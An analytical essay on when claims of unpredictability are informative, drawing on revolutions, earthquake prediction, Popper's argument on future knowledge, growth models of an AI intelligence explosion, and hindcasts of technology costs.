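In September 1977 a CIA study concluded that Iran was an island of stability, but the Shah fled sixteen months later. *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), by the economist Timur Kuran, shows how widespread the surprise was. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed, and as late as December 1978 his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In Russia in 1917, three days before the Tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious". Kuran's *Now out of Never* (2011) later explained the surprise of 1989 in Eastern Europe in the same way.

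He starts from the fact that people who dislike a government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. Joining the opposition gets safer as more people do it, so each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins.

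Take ten people with these thresholds:

$$0,\ 2,\ 2,\ 3,\ 4,\ 5,\ 6,\ 7,\ 8,\ 9$$

The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. Everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters, so no one joins. Now suppose a policeman insults one of the people with a threshold of 2, and his threshold drops to 1. He joins the lone protester. Two protesters are enough for the other person with a threshold of 2 to join, three are enough for the next, and so on until all ten are in the street. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, and an observer who had counted protesters the day before would have seen only one. Models of this kind go back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling, and the writer Tom Slee describes how in such models one incident can come to nothing while an identical one sets off a mass protest.

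*The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran 1995) concludes that revolutions will continue to surprise people. But even if nobody can predict when a revolution will start or what will trigger it, it may be possible to tell which governments are fragile. Kuran's 1989 paper measures this with what he calls revolutionary potential. If nobody openly supports the opposition at the start, revolutionary potential is the share of support that the opposition would end up with, minus the share that people must believe it has before support begins to snowball. Suppose two countries look equally quiet. In the first, a belief in 50% support is needed to start the process, which then stops at 80%, so the potential is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. In the second, a belief in 20% support is enough, and everyone ends up joining, so the potential is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.

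An outside observer may sometimes sense this potential. The columnist in Communications of the ACM recalls that the management writer Peter Drucker, in a 1989 book, used economic data and the mood of Soviet citizens to conclude that the Soviet Union would soon fall. It fell in 1991, but one correct prediction is little evidence that his method works.

In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran said that if people's preferences were written on their foreheads, we could easily foresee such upheavals. So he can say which data would help forecasters, and good anonymous surveys might reveal some of these private preferences. But publishing the results could start the revolution. In the second country above, this would happen if a report convinced people that more than 20% of them supported the opposition.

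The sociologist Charles Kurzman offers a rival explanation in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2011), which uses evidence from Iran to argue that people in a revolution are mostly confused. They act on their best guesses about what others will do, and these guesses can shift quickly in ways neither participants nor observers can predict. If he is right, a survey of private opinion might be out of date within days, and even knowing what everyone privately thought in 1977 would not have been enough to predict the revolution. This limit on prediction might be intrinsic, whereas the one Kuran describes is largely practical.

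Kuran's theory is the hardest to refute by observation. His 1989 paper covers only unanticipated revolutions, so a revolution that everybody saw coming would not count against it. The 1995 claim is easier to refute, because a run of revolutions whose timing observers predicted correctly would count heavily against it. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses a computer simulation of his theory to examine what makes the cascades it describes more or less likely. A simulation can show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real crowds behave that way.

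The political scientist Tom Pepinsky describes a better kind of check, on a related theory of financial crises. He and his co-authors modelled investors who each sell partly because they fear that others will. Their model implies that the better economic conditions are now, the less we know about the likelihood of a future crisis, and they found this pattern in their data. Because they said in advance when forecasts should be most uncertain, the data could have contradicted them.

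### Earthquakes

*Are Earthquakes Predictable?* (Kagan, 1997) observes that whether we can predict earthquakes depends on what we mean by prediction. *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) defines prediction strictly, as giving the time, place and magnitude of a future earthquake within stated limits, reliably and accurately enough to justify the cost of acting on it.

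An earthquake begins when rock slips along a fault. The seismologists argued that whether the slip soon stops or spreads into a disaster depends on countless fine details throughout a large volume of rock, which nobody can measure. Any small earthquake therefore has some chance of growing into a large one. If so, the ground is in no special state before a large earthquake, and instruments have nothing distinctive to detect. In support, they pointed out that the numbers of earthquakes of different sizes follow one regular pattern for all but the very largest, as we would expect if most large earthquakes are just small ones that didn't stop.

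The record of warning signs is poor too. Scientists have claimed thousands of them, from electrical signals to odd behaviour in animals, but generally only after the earthquake. When one group set criteria for a valid sign and invited nominations, it received 31, and none fully met them. The most famous successful prediction, at Haicheng in China in 1975, may be partly due to small tremors that began over a day earlier and could have frightened people out of their homes. The next year, an earthquake that nobody had predicted killed at least 240,000 people at Tangshan.

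Failed predictions alone would be weak evidence of a limit on prediction, but here there is also a mechanism that would explain them. The claim is also testable, because it would be refuted by a warning sign that is defined in advance, comes before most large earthquakes, and seldom appears otherwise.

The four seismologists asked whether prediction was "inherently impossible or just fiendishly difficult" and answered that in practice it didn't matter. For a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a city this week, they are right. For a government deciding what research to fund over the next fifty years, it matters a great deal. The seismologist Max Wyss made roughly this objection. Wyss, in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, compared the four to the experts who told Columbus that he couldn't reach India by sailing west, and expected that at least some earthquakes would turn out to be predictable.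 (The example doesn't help him much, since Columbus never reached India.)

None of this stops seismologists from estimating how often a region will shake over the next 30 to 100 years. Suppose that a region has a 1% chance of a damaging earthquake each year. The chance of at least one during the fifty-year life of a building is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

and an engineer can decide how strong to make the walls without knowing the date. It doesn't follow that seismologists can do the same for a particular fault. In 1985 researchers predicted a moderate earthquake near Parkfield in California within a few years, and it came in 2004. Meanwhile, severe ones struck Northridge and Kobe, on faults for which nobody had issued a long-term prediction.

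### Future knowledge

Karl Popper's argument is the most ambitious of the five, and matters most for forecasts about technology. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher attacked the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. In outline, he argued:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
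3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history.

Popper believed the second step because, if knowledge really grows, we can't know today what we will know only tomorrow. Suppose a chemist in 1900 predicts that someone will discover a new reaction in 1950, and describes the reaction in full. Chemists then have the idea in 1900, so nobody can be the first to think of it in 1950. He thought this held for calculating machines as well as people, because no predictor can work out its own future results before it has them.

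The word "only" makes Popper's claim that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow true by definition, just as it is true by definition that hard-to-predict events are hard to predict. No observation could refute it. But it isn't a restatement, because Popper gives a reason for the limit and says what it applies to. The limit is intrinsic, since no amount of data would remove it, but it applies only to the content of ideas that nobody has yet had. The course of history includes a great deal else. For example, everyone who will be thirty in 2050 has already been born.

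Even if the argument shows that we can't predict the content of a discovery, we can sometimes estimate its date. When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, nobody knew the sequence of some three billion letters they were about to read, which is why the project was needed. They planned to finish in fifteen years and announced its completion in 2003, two years early.

A defender of Popper could reply that reading a genome was a large but well-defined job, and that real discoveries don't keep to schedules. Dates do get harder to estimate when we know less about the route. Researchers running a drug trial may know the month in which they will learn the result, while mathematicians wondering when someone will prove an old conjecture have little to go on except the history of similar conjectures. But Popper's argument doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it works by showing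 that the predictor would already possess the discovery. A mathematician who gives the conjecture a 30% chance of being proved within twenty years doesn't possess the proof, so there is no contradiction. Her estimate may be bad, but we have to learn that from the record of such estimates, not from logic.

We can also often describe a discovery by its effects without knowing how it will work. In 1950 Alan Turing forecast that by 2000 computers would converse well enough to fool many people for five minutes. He could not have described the neural networks that now do this. The columnist in Communications of the ACM thought in about 2012 that computers were still not close, so Turing's forecast came true, but later than he predicted. The same columnist mentions researchers at MIT who in the 1960s expected something like today's cloud computing by the 1980s, about thirty years too early. We remember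 these forecasts because they eventually came true, so they show only that people can sometimes foresee what a discovery will do before anyone knows how to make it.

Forecasters can also predict what effects a development would have if it happened. An economist can estimate what a battery at half today's price would do to car sales without knowing any of its chemistry. Popper said explicitly that his argument left room for economists to predict what will happen under given conditions. Totals can be predictable too. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will get next year, and so decide how many examiners to hire, without foreseeing any of the inventions.

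The argument is strongest for discoveries that nobody can yet describe. For the Chicago exhibition marking the 400th anniversary of Columbus's voyage, the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world of the 1990s. They expected people to travel mainly by railway and pneumatic tube. According to the columnist, none of them foresaw quantum physics, broadcasting or the computer. Even with better methods, they couldn't have predicted when quantum physics would be discovered, because they had no idea of it.

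Such discoveries can also spoil forecasts about things that people *have* thought of. Suppose a doctor lists three possible routes to a cure, estimates the chance that each will succeed within twenty years, and combines them. If the cure comes by a fourth route, it may come much sooner than she expected. She can leave some probability for "something else" and look up how often that turned out to be the answer in the past. Popper's argument implies only that she can't say what the something else is. Likewise, his argument is a much better reason to doubt a detailed account of how someone will build an AI capable of a sudden take-off than to refuse to estimate whether or when anyone will.

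### When a restatement is worth making

After the Northridge earthquake in January 1994, rumours spread that scientists had predicted an even larger one. Geller and colleagues record that the California Institute of Technology had to announce that it could not release any predictions, since "it is impossible to predict earthquakes". In that announcement, the institute didn't explain why prediction was impossible, how far ahead the claim applied, or what data would help. The announcement was still worth making, because people were about to act on a prediction that nobody had good reason to believe.

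We can put a number on the benefit. Suppose a builder says that he is 95% sure of finishing each job on time, and he finishes half of them on time. By the formula for a constant forecast, his average Brier score is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + (0.95 - 0.5)^2 \approx 0.45$$

If a customer persuades him that he can't know this, and he starts saying 50%, his score improves to 0.25 even though he has learned nothing about building and still can't tell which jobs will be late.

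The columnist in Communications of the ACM had this sort of mistake in mind when he wrote that the most useful answer to a request for a prediction is often "I don't know". He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who checked 27,450 predictions by 284 experts and found that on the whole they did no better than random guessing. Celebrity experts tended to do worse, and humbler ones slightly better. "I don't know" is good advice for an expert who would otherwise name a year, but it is much less useful to one who has spread her forecast over fifty years, because her forecast already expresses her uncertainty.

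The correction applies equally to people who are confident that nothing will happen. Someone who says that nobody can predict floods but builds a house beside the river is acting as if they had predicted that the river won't flood.

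## Applying the test to a sudden AI take-off

Suddenness and unpredictability are different properties, though people often treat them as the same. A total eclipse of the Sun brings darkness within minutes, yet astronomers can predict it decades ahead. Slow changes can be much harder to foresee. English speakers gradually changed how they pronounced their long vowels between about 1400 and 1700, and nobody saw this coming. So showing that an AI take-off would be fast isn't enough to show that it would be unpredictable, and we can't assume that we would foresee a slow one.

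A sudden AI take-off can be forecast and still come as a surprise, because people can expect an event to different degrees. One could argue that forecasting a surprise is self-contradictory, since nobody expects a surprise and an event that somebody forecasts is no longer one. That would follow only if expectation were all or nothing. Suppose most people give a sudden take-off within thirty years a 1% chance, and one forecaster gives it 10%. If it happens, it will surprise them very much and her somewhat less. People can also be sure of an event and still be surprised by its date. If a teacher announces an unexpected test for next week, her pupils can give each day about a one in five chance, and the test will still surprise them when it comes, unless she leaves it until Friday.

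The forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction without contradicting herself, for the same reason that the wheat traders can't expect tomorrow's outlook to raise the price.

### A model in which small errors matter

There is a much better argument that a take-off is hard to predict, and it starts from feedback. AI systems can help with AI research, so better systems may produce better successors faster. Let $A$ be the capability of the best systems on some scale. A common model of the feedback is

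$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^r$$

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability grows, $c$ sets the general pace, and $r$ measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. If $r = 1$, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, so capability grows by the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest. That percentage falls over time if $r$ is below 1 and rises if $r$ is above 1.

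Start with $A = 1$. For any $r$ other than 1, the solution is

$$A(t) = \left[1 + (1-r)ct\right]^{1/(1-r)}$$

When $r$ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time $t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)c}$, and capability becomes infinite. With $c = 0.5$ a year, the model gives these values:

| $r$ | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 9.3 | 58 | about 1,000 |
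| 1.0 | 1.65 | 12 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 18 | about 1,000 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 32 | infinite | – |

After one year the highest and lowest values differ by only about 4%, which nobody could reliably detect in something as hard to measure as AI capability. After twenty years, capability has grown a thousandfold in one case, while in another the model broke down after only ten. So a forecaster who is slightly wrong about $r$ may be wrong about what kind of future to expect, as well as when to expect it.

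The dates also spread out as $r$ approaches 1 from above. If $r = 1.01$, the explosion comes after 200 years, and if $r = 1.001$, after 2,000. If a forecaster thinks $r$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.2, her median date is 20 years away, but there is a 10% chance that the explosion takes more than a century and a 1% chance that it takes more than a millennium. Her expected date is infinitely far away, so it isn't useful as a forecast, though she can still state a median and a range.

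More precise knowledge of $r$ would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't remove all of it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replaced the smooth growth in the equation with separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as capability rises. Even when an observer knows every parameter exactly, her relative uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks. If she can say only that the explosion is between five and twenty years away, then when it is much closer she may be able to say only that it is between five and twenty days away. (They warn that their results are not forecasts of AI development.)

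Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth. She sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows the starting rate and how much acceleration to look for. By their formula, if each improvement raises capability by 10% and $r$ is 1.39, she needs about 29 improvements to keep her chance of error at 5%. By then capability has grown about fifteenfold, and roughly two-thirds of the time to the explosion has passed. If each improvement is only 1%, she can tell after about two-fifths of that time. Real observers see papers and product releases instead, so they would presumably take longer.

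### What the equation leaves out

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve described past growth well, but women began having fewer children, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. People who use the equation for AI think it may describe a long stretch of growth before something stops it, and few of them expect capability to become infinite.

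The equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the *generation time*. He proves that capability can become infinite by a given date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit in before then. In a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, AI researchers run on computer chips, so doubling the speed of the chips halves the time they need to double it again. If the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if each doubling takes at least a month, at most 48 can fit.

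If each generation takes a full year, capability in the case $r = 1.2$ stays finite but still grows explosively. It reaches about 370 after ten years, instead of infinity, and about 220 billion after twenty. With $r = 1$ and the same yearly steps, it would reach about 3,300 after twenty years.

Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up while machines replace people in the loop, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the generation time can't get any shorter, and finally level off. It might level off because of the physical limits of computing, the limits of neural networks, or a lack of training data on some subject. These limits could stop growth at very different points, so even a forecaster who was sure of an explosion wouldn't know how capable the resulting systems would be.

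Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If AI supplies a million ideas a day but the laboratory can test only a thousand, additional ideas add very little. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. They list human labour, data and computing for training as other possible bottlenecks.

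AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The total computing falls by almost half, but further improvements to that process barely reduce it, because the other process still needs as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which $r$ is above 1 for a while and then drops. The table above assumes that $r$ never changes, which is probably its least realistic assumption.

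Finally, the value of $r$ depends on the scale we use to measure capability. If we measure the square of capability, $r = 1.2$ becomes $r = 1.1$ and $c$ doubles, although every event still happens on the same date. If we take the logarithm, steady percentage growth becomes linear. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have improved roughly linearly while their odds of beating a given player have improved exponentially. So a claim about the exact value of $r$ is meaningless unless we specify how we measure $A$. The choice among these scales doesn't affect whether capability reaches infinity, since capability becomes infinite exactly when its square or its logarithm does.

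### Do better researchers outrun harder problems?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design even better ones, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Vinge argued that machines could test ideas far faster than we can, which is another reason to expect the process to be quick.

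Good's conclusion doesn't follow. In the row of the table with $r = 0.9$, every system builds a better successor, as he said, but each percentage gain takes longer than the one before. Hanson objected to Vinge on similar grounds. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, so a smarter designer also faces harder problems, and we have to know which effect is larger.

Thorstad, a philosopher, makes the most careful case for expecting research problems to get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity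 fell eighteenfold, so they needed far more people and money to keep up that pace.

These examples show that ideas get harder to find, which hardly anyone on the other side denies. Economists have long had a way to include this. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the growth of knowledge is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labour, $\delta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ says how much extra researchers help, and $\beta$ says how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed and $\beta$ is positive, the exponent on $A$ is below 1 and there is no explosion.

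But now let AI do all the research, and let $A$ stand for how efficiently it uses computers. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. Substituting this gives

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

In this model, growth explodes if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, even though each idea is harder to find than the last. Thorstad's chip example fits the model rather well. Adding researchers kept progress going for over forty years, and those researchers were humans, so the chips couldn't produce more of them.

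He also argues that an explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth would have to continue while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude. This objection is strong against the claim that an explosion is nearly certain, but much weaker against a 10% estimate, because lowering that estimate to 0.1% also requires evidence about $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The record of drugs and crops provides some evidence, but drugs and crops never helped do the research that improved them, as AI might.

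Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* was an early attempt to quantify this. He measured progress towards automation largely by the computing power used to train AI, and included the contribution of automated work to further progress. Cunningham and colleagues treat the report as one of the two foundations of the economic literature on the subject. In 2026 Davidson and three economists, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, published a more general model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In it, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Both effects counteract diminishing returns, so a forecaster who looked only at AI software could underestimate the chance of an explosion.

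The largest claim of this kind came in September 2026, in a paper summarised in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that because AI systems can be copied, automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take months or less. They also say that limits on hardware, work that is hard to automate, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

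Li and colleagues give the central estimates from the paper's supplementary materials as $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r = 1.39$. If capability initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, it reaches infinity in the equation after about 17 months. With $r = 1.1$, it would take over five years.

The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the research labour more than doubles the rate of discovery. But in the usual version of Jones's model $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If $\lambda$ were exactly 1 and $\beta$ stayed at 1.01, then $r$ would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. This is only a rough check, since someone who estimated a lower $\lambda$ from the same history might well estimate a lower $\beta$ too. Still, the paper's central estimate could imply an explosion where the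 usual version of the model does not.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out from data which side we are on now. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the laboratories stopped adding people and computing power, which is the same as asking whether $r$ is above 1. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

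- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- the number of index points that better algorithms add. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.
- the proportional increase in research effort that one more index point brings, which nobody has measured properly.

The third number must therefore be more than $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$, which means each additional point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that amount.

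For a rough estimate of the actual figure, they took Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and since

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

this is about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, the gain over the 16 points would have had to be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

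Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 15% assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they list other estimates ranging from 1.5 times to 10 times, which partly measure different things. Their formula gives a threshold of about 7% for 10 times, which the loop already meets, and about 40% for 1.5 times, which it is far from meeting. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

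This result is consistent with the September paper's estimate of 1.39, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop while people still do much of the work, and the September paper's figure is for a time when AI does all of it. The value of $r$ could therefore be below 1 now and rise above it as laboratories automate more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which this change can happen before anyone sees progress accelerate. In the same model, progress can also be fast without amplifying itself, for example because researchers were more productive to begin with. If companies share improvements, the whole industry can cross the threshold even though no single company has.

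According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to letting AI agents write whole files.

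These changes are striking, but it is hard to estimate $r$ from them. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI was doing. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Some published figures measure what laboratories spend on AI rather than what they get for it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from near zero in February to about \$600 in late August. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. They also note OpenAI's warning that its research was growing partly because it had more computing power, and that people still had to steer the work.

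Other tests suggest that the loop is weaker. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, very roughly estimated that human work cost \$2,500 for each one-per-cent gain. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to \$10,000 each to continue from an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by METR's Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026), offers a possible explanation. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can only reach the low branches. The robot clears these very quickly, and after that the pickers are nearly as slow as before. If this is right, we can infer little about the following year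 from a burst of progress when a laboratory starts using agents.

Experts draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that some observers see AI's growing part in research as the start of full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of software tools. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. The laboratory staff have seen more of the work, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in it, so it is hard to say which group's view deserves more weight.

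### What would narrow it down

In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15% threshold say the most uncertain link in the loop is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A laboratory could measure this link by randomly choosing some research teams to get a new model, leaving the others with the old one, and comparing their progress after a few months. If the new model scored three points higher on the index and the teams that had it got 10% more done, the gain would be about 3% per point, well below most estimates of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ask for roughly this kind of experiment, along with figures for how quickly algorithms improve inside laboratories and how much the laboratories spend on staff,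 on experiments and on running AI researchers. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Ord would add the generation time to these measurements, and suggests that governments might require laboratories to report it.

Much of the limit on forecasting is therefore practical, since laboratories already have some of the data and could collect more. But the experiment would measure $r$ only for existing models. Ord points out that we can't infer from the returns over any finite period whether growth will eventually reach infinity, because that depends on returns at levels of capability nobody has reached. For example, a laboratory could find that $r$ is 1.1 today and still run out of good ideas next year.

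### Which claims about take-off pass

Saying only that nobody can predict a take-off because nothing like it has ever happened restates our ignorance. But some more specific claims do well on the four questions about cause, scope, useful data and possible refutation.

The claim that we can't yet say whether AI progress will start to accelerate by itself is a finding. We can't say because small differences around $r = 1$ lead to very different futures. The claim applies mainly to long-range forecasts, since these differences hardly matter over one year but matter enormously over twenty. Better data on research productivity would help. Another year of watching capability rise would help much less, because the laboratories keep adding staff and computers at the same time. The claim would be false if experiments put the gain per index point clearly on one side of every reasonable threshold.

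The date of an explosion is also unpredictable for identifiable reasons, at least in the model of Li and colleagues. Random timing alone keeps the relative uncertainty about the remaining time from shrinking, and uncertainty about $r$ adds a long tail of late dates. Forecasters can still estimate the chance of an explosion within ten years.

We know rather more about speed. A take-off that lasted only days would need either an enormous gain from each generation of systems or generations that took hours. So a forecaster can ask how long it now takes to train and test a new model, which steps could be shortened, and by how much. Her estimate may be a wide range, but she can still learn something about the speed.

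The growth model doesn't support the claim that the world after a take-off is unknowable. It leaves out governments, laws and everyone except researchers, so we couldn't use it to predict what happens to them even if we knew $r$ exactly. The equation stops working when the curve reaches infinity in year 10, but that doesn't show that all our other knowledge stops applying too, or that nobody can know anything about year 11.

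## Checking how far ahead forecasts have kept their accuracy

A growth model can show why small errors might ruin a long-range forecast, but we need a record of old forecasts to measure how quickly real ones go wrong. We can make the claim that the distant future is unpredictable checkable by taking many forecasts of one kind, grouping them by how far ahead they were made, and scoring each group against a simple baseline. The scores show how much better than the baseline the forecasts were at five, ten and twenty years, and sometimes how far ahead they stopped being better.

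Anyone who starts a twenty-year test now will have to wait until 2046 for the result. Researchers avoid the wait by checking forecasts written down decades ago or by *hindcasting*. In a hindcast, a researcher picks a date in the past, makes a forecast by a fixed method using only data from before that date, and compares it with what happened next. The method has to be fixed, like a formula that uses only the numbers put into it, because a person relying on judgment can't forget what happened.

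### What technologies will cost

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made hindcasts of the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, beer and milk.

Their model is a *random walk with drift*. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. (A change of 0.1 in the logarithm is a change of roughly 10% in the cost.) Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount $\mu$, called the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$:

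$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Nothing pulls the cost back to its old path after a shock, so the shocks add up.

A forecaster doesn't know $\mu$. She takes the average change over the past $m$ years and assumes it will continue for the next $\tau$ years. She can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and if each has variance $K^2$, then $\tau$ of them have a combined variance of $\tau K^2$. She has also misjudged the drift, because past shocks distorted her average. An average of $m$ changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and since she repeats the same mistake every year for $\tau$ years, it contributes $\tau^2K^2/m$. The variance of her total error is therefore

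$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Suppose she has twenty past changes to work from and the yearly noise $K$ is 0.1. Five years ahead, the bracket is $5 + 25/20 = 6.25$. Multiplying its square root, 2.5, by $K$ gives a typical error of 0.25 in the logarithm, which is a factor of $e^{0.25} \approx 1.3$ in the cost. About two times in three, the actual cost will be within that factor of her forecast. Twenty years ahead, the bracket is $20 + 400/20 = 40$, and the typical error is a factor of about 1.9. The table shows how the factor depends on the length of the record.

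| Past yearly changes used | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

With only five past changes, most of the twenty-year error comes from misjudging the drift, and a longer record would help a great deal. Even an unlimited record leaves a factor of 1.6, because nothing in the past costs tells her about future shocks. Data of another kind might, such as news of a factory under construction, so this is a limit on the method and not necessarily an intrinsic one. (If she also has to estimate $K$ from the same $m$ changes, her average squared error, measured against that estimate, is larger by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$. That is 12% for twenty changes, but it doubles the figure for five.)

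To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went through each technology's record year by year, used the latest five changes to estimate the drift, and forecast every later year they had data for. Using only five changes made the forecasts rather poor but left many years to check. The test included 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's recent noise to pool steady technologies with volatile ones.

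The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond concluded that a surprise in one year tends to continue into the next. If 63% of each year's surprise is repeated the following year, the model fits the errors well across all twenty horizons. They chose 63% to produce this fit, so the overall size of the errors is not an independent test of the model, though their growth with the horizon is a better test. Allowing for repeated surprises raises the error factors in the example with twenty past changes from 1.3 to about 1.4 at five years, and from 1.9 to about 2.4 at twenty.

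Longer records also improved forecasts about as much as the model implies. Farmer and Lafond show this for up to sixteen past changes and found much the same with up to 35, though only five technologies had records that long. If drifts changed often, old data would have misled forecasters and longer records would have helped less. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted, but few records were long enough to test this well.

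### A large error can go with high skill

Whether an error factor of 2.4 is bad depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is to predict that the cost won't change.

Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, with a yearly noise of 0.24. Under the corrected formula, a twenty-year forecast based on twenty past changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about eight, while the trend reduces the cost by a factor of about 21,000 over the same period. The forecast's expected squared error (in logarithms) is 96% lower than that of predicting no change, so its skill is 96%.

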